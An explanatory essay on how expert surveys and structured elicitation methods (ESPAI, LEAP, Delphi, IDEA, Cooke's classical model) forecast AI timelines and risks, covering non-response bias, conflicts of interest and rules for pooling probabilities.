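The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, drew on its own community for a 2025 survey with 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of those respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher could easily hold both views if she thinks AGI will come from methods nobody has invented yet. O'Donovan and colleagues also left AGI undefined, so their respondents may have meant different things by it.

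The same caution applies to the surveys' results on extinction. Only 3% of the London respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI, while ESPAI's median respondent gave extinction or something similarly severe a 5% chance. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation. False information was also the most widespread concern in ESPAI, where 86% of respondents called it a substantial or extreme concern.

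For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute first decided which kinds of expertise it wanted, then recruited separate groups of computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Readers can therefore see whether the economists disagree with the people building the systems, which they could not do if the experts all came from a single list of authors. The panel is meant to last three years, so if few people leave, a shift in its median is more likely to come from members changing their minds than from turnover.

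ESPAI draws a new list of experts each time, and its organisers expanded from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023. They checked whether this explained the earlier forecast dates in 2023 and found that respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest. LEAP's design also has drawbacks, because its organisers decide who is a leading expert, and an economist who agrees to make forecasts for three years may not think like the colleagues who refused.

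### People who decline and people who skip

Survey researchers distinguish unit non-response, where someone doesn't take the survey at all, from item non-response, where someone takes it but skips a question, such as one about extinction. Critics of ESPAI have sometimes confused the two. They have also mistakenly counted people as skipping questions that the organisers showed only to a random subset of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question.

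AI Impacts calculates how much dropouts could have skewed the result. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Suppose the missing 5% were the people least concerned about extinction. In a group of 100, the true median has 50 people below it. Five of them are missing, so 45 of the 95 recorded answers are below the true median, which puts it at about the 47.5th percentile of those answers. If another 5%, again the least concerned, skipped the question, it would be at about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%, because many people gave exactly that answer, so dropping out and skipping can't have produced the result.

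The same argument does not work for people who declined. Of every 100 researchers whom the invitation reached, 85 did not reply. Whatever the other 15 wrote, the true median would be zero if all 85 would have put the chance of extinction at zero, and 100% if they would all have said 100%. Once more than half of a group is missing, the remaining answers put no limit on the median.

The responses put only very loose limits on proportions. About 1,560 people, or 8% of the researchers the invitation reached, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The true share could be anywhere from 8% to 94%, which is the figure if everyone who didn't respond agreed with them.

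### How strong would selection have to be?

In a comment on Grace's post announcing the survey results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who did. This criticism is serious, and it doesn't assume that all the missing researchers hold the same extreme view.

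Suppose that only half of the invited researchers would give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more. The survey would still have found 58% if 17.3% of that half replied and 12.7% of the other half did. So if worried researchers were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as unworried ones, the true median would be below 5%, though it might still be 2% or 3%. A gap of that size is plausible, since women replied at 66% of the overall rate and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%. The highly cited authors had much the same opinions as everyone else, so their low reply rate did little to skew the results.

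AI Impacts has several replies:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third page mentioned extinction.
- The organisers' names and connections to AI safety seem to have made little difference. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on replies, although it says this was not a careful experiment.
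- Few respondents were enthusiasts. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.
- A response rate of 15% is normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

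The last reply doesn't help much, since a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal. The fourth is the best. If committed worriers had produced the 5% median, it should have fallen when AI Impacts excluded them, and it didn't. But even the respondents who had hardly thought about the subject had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on it. Researchers who consider all long-range forecasts of AI worthless would probably delete an email about "the future of AI progress" whether or not it mentioned extinction, and no subgroup of respondents can represent them.

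In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them cited the consequences they expected from such research, among other motives. We can't infer much about the rest from so few volunteers.

Some of the known gaps in who responded would have made AI seem further off or safer. People who had studied in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction. We can therefore safely conclude that a small group of activists did not create ESPAI's results and that thousands of publishing researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but not that the median for the whole field is 5%.

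AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. Suppose organisers picked 300 authors at random, offered each $500 and got replies from 210. That would cost $105,000, about what ESPAI spent on payments. With 30% missing, the true median of the 300 must lie between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the recorded answers, even if all the missing answers were at the same extreme. Sampling error would add several percentage points of uncertainty, because 300 is a small sample. Even so, 210 answers at a 70% response rate would limit the possible selection bias, which 2,778 answers at a 15% response rate can't do.

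### Experts with something to gain

An engineer at an AI company may hold shares that rise when people believe AGI is near. A professor may depend on grants that go to whatever seems urgent, and a safety researcher may depend on donors who fear catastrophe. These interests can affect survey answers even when everyone answers honestly, because people tend to join organisations whose outlook they share and then hear that outlook repeated.

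Excluding such people would be a poor solution, because the survey would lose a lot of knowledge along with some bias. The staff who told Sacher and colleagues to expect Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 have a stake in the answer, but they may also have used models that the public hasn't seen. Organisers can instead ask respondents about their employer, shares and grants, and publish the answers separately for each group. AI Impacts separated answers by employer, and researchers in industry and academia both gave median extinction probabilities of at least 5%. The London team found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is consistent with interests influencing opinions, but people who worry less may also be more willing to work for firms.

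Organisers have interests too. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for ESPAI, and both also fund work on risks from AI. AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to put the bias back. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that somebody tilted the results, and the organisers also registered their analysis in advance and published the anonymised data. Still, a team with other concerns might not have asked so much about extinction. The London team's choices deserve the same scrutiny. The team works on responsible innovation, asked researchers what one thing worried them most, and concluded that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

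### Answers that arrive late

The London survey closed in July 2024. Tech Brew (2025) covered its first results the following April, and the full paper appeared in March 2026. By the time OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the opinions in the paper were more than two years old.

ESPAI's organisers published their 2023 results within three months, but the journal version came out in October 2025, when results from the 2024 round were still "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published those results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". (AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.) Anyone who quotes 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI should therefore add that the estimate dates from October 2023.

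Even a short delay between surveying experts and reporting the results can leave their forecasts out of date. LEAP's experts forecast how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the organisers wrote up the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

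Delay is most harmful when the question is whether a technology has already crossed a threshold, because one new system can change the answer. Opinions about who should be responsible for AI's effects probably go out of date more slowly.

### What organisers have to disclose

A reader who knows only that "4,000 AI researchers" or "76% of experts" hold a view can't tell how far to trust it. To make a survey usable, its organisers should publish at least:

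- **The list.** Who could have received an invitation, and how the organisers found them. For a panel chosen by hand, this includes the criteria and how many people refused.
- **The count at every stage.** How many invitations went out, failed, and led to an opened, partly answered or finished questionnaire, and how many answers the organisers removed and why. AI Impacts criticised the London team for apparently excluding a fifth of its completed questionnaires. The paper explains that the team kept only those whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form.
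- **The invitation.** Its exact words, the names and logos on it, and any payment.
- **The missing people.** Whatever the organisers know about those who didn't reply, such as their country, seniority and employer, and whether respondents from under-represented groups answered differently.
- **The interests.** Who paid for the survey, and how answers differed between respondents with and without a financial stake.
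- **The dates.** The days on which people answered, placed beside the headline result, since readers will otherwise assume that the opinions are as new as the publication.
- **The questions and answers.** The full questionnaire, the number of people who saw each question, and the anonymised data.

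## Structured elicitation: Delphi rounds, discussion and test questions

Even a survey that everybody answers records only each expert's first reply. In the flour vat example, the food chemist's colleagues tended to quote running costs and leave out construction costs. A one-off poll would include their mistake in the median, but in a structured panel an engineer could point it out and the others could revise their forecasts before anyone combined them. The organisers could also find out which panellists tend to overrate their knowledge.

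Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements. In the Delphi method, experts revise anonymous answers over several rounds. The IDEA protocol adds a discussion, and Cooke's classical model tests the experts on questions whose answers the organisers can check.

### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at RAND in the 1950s. Their aim, according to Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, was to get the most reliable consensus they could from a group of experts. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires, which goes roughly like this:

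1. Each expert answers privately.
2. The organisers send everyone the group's median and its interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. The experts answer again.
3. Anyone still outside that range either revises the answer or defends it, and the organisers pass the arguments on without names.
4. The experts answer a last time, and the median becomes the group's answer.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains the purpose of each feature. Anonymity keeps forceful people from dominating, which matters because he saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Written feedback cuts out talk that serves members' own interests rather than the problem. Taking a median means nobody has to pretend to agree.

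Dalkey tested the method in 1968, mostly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. He asked them things they could estimate but didn't know, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. In a separate comparison, groups using questionnaires were more accurate than groups talking face to face on 13 questions out of 20, which could easily be chance. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and less accurate on 2, than groups that used whatever method they liked.

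Feedback helped more often than it hurt, though Dalkey called the improvement small. He tested students on almanac facts rather than specialists on forecasts.

### Learning or conformity

Experts on a Delphi panel nearly always agree more at the end than at the start. This can happen because they learn from one another, but also because people dislike standing out from a group, so convergence alone does not show that the panel's judgement has improved.

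Suppose five experts expect vat flour to become as cheap as wheat flour in 2032, 2036, 2040, 2050 and 2080. After seeing the median, 2040, each moves halfway towards it, so their new answers are 2036, 2038, 2040, 2045 and 2060. The median is still 2040 because nobody has crossed it. The gap between the earliest and latest dates has shrunk from 48 years to 24, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

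Dalkey found both learning and conformity. Students whose first answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and made bigger changes. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, so the changes reflected some real information. But the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the truth. The students who kept their first answers were, on the whole, more accurate than those who changed them. This explains part of the improvement, because the group average gets better when the less accurate members move towards the rest.

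Before any feedback, close agreement was a useful sign of accuracy, since the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers. After feedback, the same degree of agreement went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged more than their gain in accuracy justified.

He also tried passing on the students' reasons, but this made the answers no more accurate than passing on the numbers alone. The result is some evidence against the idea that Delphi works by spreading good arguments. But the students were guessing the number of telephones in Africa and probably had few good arguments to share. An engineer who knows what a vat costs to build, by contrast, has something to teach a chemist who forgot to include that cost.

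RAND later published a much harsher verdict, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which judged the method by the standards of social experiments and called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman would have kept it only as an informal aid to thinking. His criticism is a good reason not to treat a narrow final range as a measure of how much the experts know. Organisers should publish the first-round answers beside the last, and ask experts who changed their answers why they did so. The criticism doesn't show that Delphi makes forecasts worse, and Dalkey's results suggest that it usually doesn't.

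### A Delphi panel on AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put Delphi to work on 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through their own database of authors and conference attendees, nominations by participants, a public sign-up form and professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and the nominations, through which they invited 826 people, and 163 of those finished. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. (A sign-up form may attract worried people, as the authors acknowledge.)

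The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

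By the end, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming nobody took new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

The paper reports the panellists' final opinions but not how far they moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback mattered. Even small movements would be hard to interpret, because the later questionnaires came with each panellist's earlier ratings filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to change nothing. The team has made its data public, so other researchers may be able to look into this.

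The experts did not reach a consensus on those probabilities of catastrophe. They still disagreed sharply after three rounds, and the published figures are averages. Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. The rule required at least 90% of the ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. It also required a majority to choose the median itself, but the paper gives the threshold as 60% in one place and 50% in another. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This difference is all the more striking because the 90% condition is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, where three of the five possible answers lie within a point of the median, than at the end,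 where only two do.

The written comments also showed that panellists had interpreted the questions about the welfare of AI systems differently, some thinking of harm to the systems and others of harm to people. The team therefore left those ratings out of its main charts. A poll that collected only numbers would have produced an average for that risk without revealing that it was meaningless.

Three rounds of feedback can't show whether the panellists are well calibrated. Saeri and colleagues concede that the panellists are risk specialists without a forecasting record and may be less well calibrated than forecasters.

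### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The Australian ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues developed it as a relative of Delphi that lets experts talk to one another:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert researches the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** Everyone sees the estimates, and a facilitator leads a discussion of why they differ. The group clears up ambiguous wording and shares evidence, but doesn't try to agree.
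3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Under the protocol, each expert estimates a quantity by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from settling on a favourite number and adding a little on each side. Suppose an expert thinks that vat flour will cost between $0.40 and $1.00 a kilo in 2035, with a best guess of $0.60, and is 60% sure of the range. To make the experts' ranges comparable, the organisers can adjust them all to 90% confidence. In the simplest method, they multiply the distance from her best guess to each end of her range by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which gives a new range of $0.30 to $1.20.

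One of Dalkey's experiments followed nearly the same order. Twenty-three students estimated alone, saw the group's figures, estimated again, talked in groups of two or three, and then gave private final answers. The discussion added almost nothing, improving the overall median on 9 questions and worsening it on 8. As with the written reasons, the students may have had too little to tell each other.

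Better evidence could come from the forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters, where Burgman's group also competed. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* says the group's "Australian Delphi" method reportedly did well, but that nobody had released the data.

The protocol could help with AI thresholds that depend on several uncertain quantities. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the extra harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. They currently use their own illustrative assumptions for these numbers, but would like to replace them with IDEA estimates, incident records and test results. A panel could discuss each factor separately, which is easier than arguing about total harm, and see which factor its members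 disagree about.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built his method around testing how well experts judge uncertainty, which Delphi and IDEA don't require. Besides the questions the organisers care about, each expert answers about ten test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. For every question, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, above the 95th 5% of the time, and between them the other 90%.

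The *calibration score* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one did. Take an expert whose 90% ranges contain only 5 of 10 true values. If she were well calibrated, each range would have a 10% chance of missing, and the probability of five or more misses would be

C(10,5) × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ + C(10,6) × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴ + … + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0016,

where C(10,5) = 252 is the number of ways to choose which five ranges miss. Her score is therefore about 0.0016, and she is almost certainly overconfident.

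This is a simplification, because the full score also uses the median. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p is the expected share for a bin and s is the actual share, the mismatch is the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bins. This is multiplied by twice the number of questions, and the result is converted to a probability using a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. Our expert would get 0.014 at best on the full score. The full score also penalises experts whose ranges are so wide that they almost always contain the true value.

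Calibration alone would reward vague answers, so Cooke added an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. The organisers first set a scale that runs slightly beyond the lowest and highest values anyone gave. For each of the four bins, r is the share of the scale that the bin covers, and the score is the sum of p × ln(p/r). On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 has bins covering 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale, and scores

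2 × [0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.10)] ≈ 1.15.

With percentiles of 30, 50 and 70, she would score 0.55, so halving her range roughly doubles her information score. The organisers average this score over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless her calibration score falls below a cut-off, in which case she gets no weight at all. Here is how three panellists in the vat example might fare, using the simplified calibration score and a cut-off of 0.05:

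| | Engineer | Economist | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values inside the 90% ranges | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.0016 |
| Typical 90% range | 30 to 70 | 40 to 60 | 45 to 55 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 54% | 46% | 0% |

The baker gave the most precise answers, but precision can't make up for missing the true value half the time, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few.

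The organisers try the possible cut-offs and keep the one that makes the weighted group forecast score best on the test questions. This can leave a single expert with all the weight, as one version of the method did in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) looked at in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

### Do the weights improve forecasts?

The alternative to performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights scored better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but that comparison favoured performance weights because it used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them. They then set the weights with 80% of the test questions and judged them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split, and performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert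 forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

Other researchers got weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the others and checked the forecast for the missing one. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

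Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. Leaving out one of the tails gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The weighted forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the missing toss it has to predict was a tail. Leaving out a question always helps the experts who did badly on it. This is a sound objection to Clemen's test, though it doesn't show how large the advantage of performance weights would be in a fair test.

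These comparisons also depend on the score used, which is the product of calibration and information, the same quantity that the method tries to maximise. On questions not used to set the weights, Cooke and colleagues found that performance-weighted forecasts had a lower average calibration score than equally weighted ones, 0.43 against 0.54, but scored higher overall because they were more precise. Both calibration scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. However, the weights do little to help someone whose main worry is false confidence.

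Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the central forecasts were from the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted forecasts did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights did. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the weights themselves cut errors by a factor of only about 1.13. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which any panel can do without test questions.

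Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of these studies, but the data are public. They support a modest advantage for performance weights in most panels. In one of Colson and Cooke's studies, San Diego, equal weights did better no matter how they divided the questions. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and seven of those got no weight with some choices of questions and all of it with others.

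### Test questions for a threshold nobody has crossed

Experts have no track record on AGI, so their test questions have to be about something else. Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining an experiment that would settle the real question, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not yet published. For vat flour, these might include a pilot plant's yield last month or its electricity use per kilo.

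A panel on AGI could use several kinds of question:

- **Unpublished results.** What share of 50 office tasks did a new model complete in a trial that the testers haven't reported yet?
- **Results due soon.** What will the best score on a given benchmark be in three months?
- **Official statistics.** What share of firms will say that they use AI in the next government survey?

The last kind matters if the threshold involves adoption or economic effects, because someone who predicts benchmark scores well may know little about firms. Ten questions would be enough to identify an expert who misses half the time, but not to rank the good ones. In the table above, the engineer's one miss and the economist's two are both quite consistent with perfect calibration.

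The best evidence that skill on test questions might carry over to judging the threshold itself comes from an experiment in which Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 shuffled panels of imaginary experts, giving each expert a randomly chosen panellist's answer to each question. If the real experts had differed only by luck, their panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Some people are therefore consistently better than their colleagues at judging how much they know. About three quarters of the 530 experts were so poorly calibrated that they failed a standard statistical test. If an engineer's test answers show that she is overconfident about next month's benchmark scores, they give us no reason to trust her narrow range for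 when AGI will arrive.

But the shuffling shows only that skill carries over from one test question to another. The real questions in these studies rarely get answers that anyone can check, which is why the organisers needed experts. Long-range forecasts of AI may also depend on something that test questions hardly cover, such as what benchmark gains mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about this, and we could not tell from their test scores which of them was right. If all the experts are wrong in the same direction, no set of weights can correct the error. LEAP's panel was wrong in this way when its median forecast for 2030 was a programming score that an AI system reached years earlier.

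Test questions are therefore more useful for identifying overconfident experts than for finding the one who is right about AGI. A panel on an unprecedented threshold should be reluctant to give one person all the weight for scoring best on ten short-term questions. It can publish two versions of the forecast, one weighted by performance and one weighted equally. If the two are close, the choice of weights hardly matters. If they are decades apart, readers should know that the date depends on whether skill at short-term questions carries over to AGI.

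## Combining the answers

After deciding how much weight each expert gets, by Cooke's method or any other, organisers still need a rule for combining the answers into one number. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that vat flour will be as cheap as wheat flour by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% and 90%. Even if all five count equally, four common rules would give panel forecasts of 29%, 14%, 10% and 3%.

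### Four pooling rules

The *mean of probabilities* is the ordinary average:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.90) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.29

The *median* is the middle answer, 10%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes more work. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p has odds of o = p ÷ (1 − p), and 10% becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 9. The organisers multiply the odds from all n experts, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

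O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O ÷ (1 + O)

For the five experts, O is about 0.17 and the pooled probability is 14%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some writers call this "averaging log odds".)

*Extremizing* moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. A common way to do it is to raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

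extremized probability = Oᵃ ÷ (1 + Oᵃ)

With a = 2, the five experts' pooled forecast falls from 14% to 3%.

The mean and the odds method differ most when somebody gives a very low or very high probability. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give forecasts of 1% and 10%, which the mean combines into 5.5% and the odds method into about 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the odds method's result falls by about two thirds, to 1.0%. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory, but only if the extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value. An expert who says 0.1% may know something the other doesn't, or she may just be overconfident.

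### When each rule makes sense

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from the same two forecasts and defends 5.5%. Suppose one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the other has nothing to add, and we can't tell which is which. Each has a 50% chance of being the one to trust, so the probability we want is the plain average of theirs. The same reasoning applies to two models with incompatible assumptions, if one of them is roughly right.

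The mean also keeps forecasts of dates consistent. Suppose three experts divide their probability among three periods in which vat flour might become cheap: before 2035, from 2035 to 2049, and 2050 or later (including never). Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives every period 33.3%, totalling 100%. The odds method gives every period 32.5%, totalling about 97%, and the median gives every period 25%, totalling 75%. The organisers could scale the figures up to 100%, but then their forecast for "before 2035" would depend on whether they had also asked about the later periods. The post, which makes this argument with three abstract events, treats it as decisive against the odds method. That seems too strong, because the inconsistency is a serious problem for a panel that forecasts a range of dates but much less of one for a panel that gives a single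 probability for a single event.

The odds method is easiest to justify when experts have followed the same news but stopped at different points. One commenter on the post simulated this situation. The probability of an event drifts as evidence arrives, each expert looks once at a random time, and nobody knows who looked last. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from experts who looked later and know more, so those forecasts should count for more. The odds method did better than the mean across a wide range of settings. The commenter added that the odds method and the median also consistently beat the mean on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, though the gaps were small, at less than 0.01 in the average Brier score.

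Another comment gives an example where the mean seems to do badly. Ten people estimate the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet. The odds method gives about 1 in 20 million and the median gives 1 in 100 million. A reply to the comment applies the same ten numbers to the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people work out how unlikely a random match would be, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the mean is far too low, but it is still much better than the odds method or the median. No formula can distinguish these cases, because the numbers are identical, so the organisers have to find out why the tenth person disagrees.

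If they can't find out, and some of the answers are probably typing errors or jokes, the median is the safest choice. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. In the panel of five, the most optimistic expert could lower her forecast from 90% to 11% without changing the median.

Extremizing makes sense when experts hold different pieces of evidence. In the forum post's example, an event starts with a 50% chance, and two experts each find independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so someone who had both would divide them by nine and arrive at 10%. The mean, the median and the odds method all give 25%, because they can't produce a figure outside the range of the experts' answers. Extremizing with a = 2 gives exactly 10%. If n experts start from even odds, the correct power is n when they share no evidence and 1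 when they have all seen the same evidence. Most panels share some evidence, so the correct power for them is somewhere in between.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains extremizing in much this way, as a correction for differences in the information forecasters use. There is good evidence that it can help. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a version with one adjustable number on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. It beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts.

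Still, extremizing is risky for a threshold that no technology has crossed. Moving a forecast away from 50% assumes that the experts started at 50%. Suppose two experts started at 10%, and independent evidence persuaded each of them to go up to 25%. Each has found evidence that triples the odds, so the correct combined answer is 50%, but extremizing with a = 2 again gives 10%. The organisers also have to choose a value for a. Satopää and his co-authors could check theirs against known outcomes, but the organisers of an AGI panel would have to use a value from geopolitical forecasting and hope that their experts' knowledge overlaps as much as those forecasters' did. It seems better to publish the forecast without extremizing it.

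### Reanalysing the 2023 survey of AI researchers

ESPAI shows how much these choices matter in practice. The raw answers differed in format and time horizon, so analysts can't pool them directly. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve from a standard family, to each person's three points, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski checked the individual curves and found that many of the bad ones matched two of the points but not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance that machines would take longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. This happened because the fitting procedure minimised squared differences between probabilities, so it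 treated a move from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than a move from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced them with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but the pooled result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Replacing the mean with the median made a bigger difference. Most respondents give low probabilities for the early years, but a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. The mean falls below the median in the distant future, when most give high probabilities but a minority stay near zero. The median forecast is therefore narrower, starting later and finishing earlier. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether he takes the middle probability for each year or the middle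 year for each probability. The mean lacks this property, and a mean of years is useless here because a few enormous answers dominate it.

His last change was to combine the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), despite the gap between them. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give the two questions equal weight.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
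|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year for occupations. Adamczewski's table has 2110, a difference he doesn't explain.)

In the last column, the 80% year for both questions together is 2103, which is earlier than for either question alone. The median caused this. Adding the occupation answers can't have, because the mean of both sets would have reached 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843. If a quarter of respondents think machines will never be able to do every job, the mean can never rise above 75%, however certain everyone else is, but the median can reach 100%. So 2103 is a fair summary of what the middle respondents think, but it leaves out the people who expect full automation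 to take many centuries, whose answers are largely responsible for the 2843 figure.

Other organisers don't pool whole curves. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the median of its forecasters' median years, which gives 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. That is 17 years earlier than ESPAI's date for tasks, but the pooling rule may not be the cause. The forecasters were different people, they answered about two years later, and their definition covered only cognitive tasks and didn't mention cost.

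### Zeros, ones and two peaks

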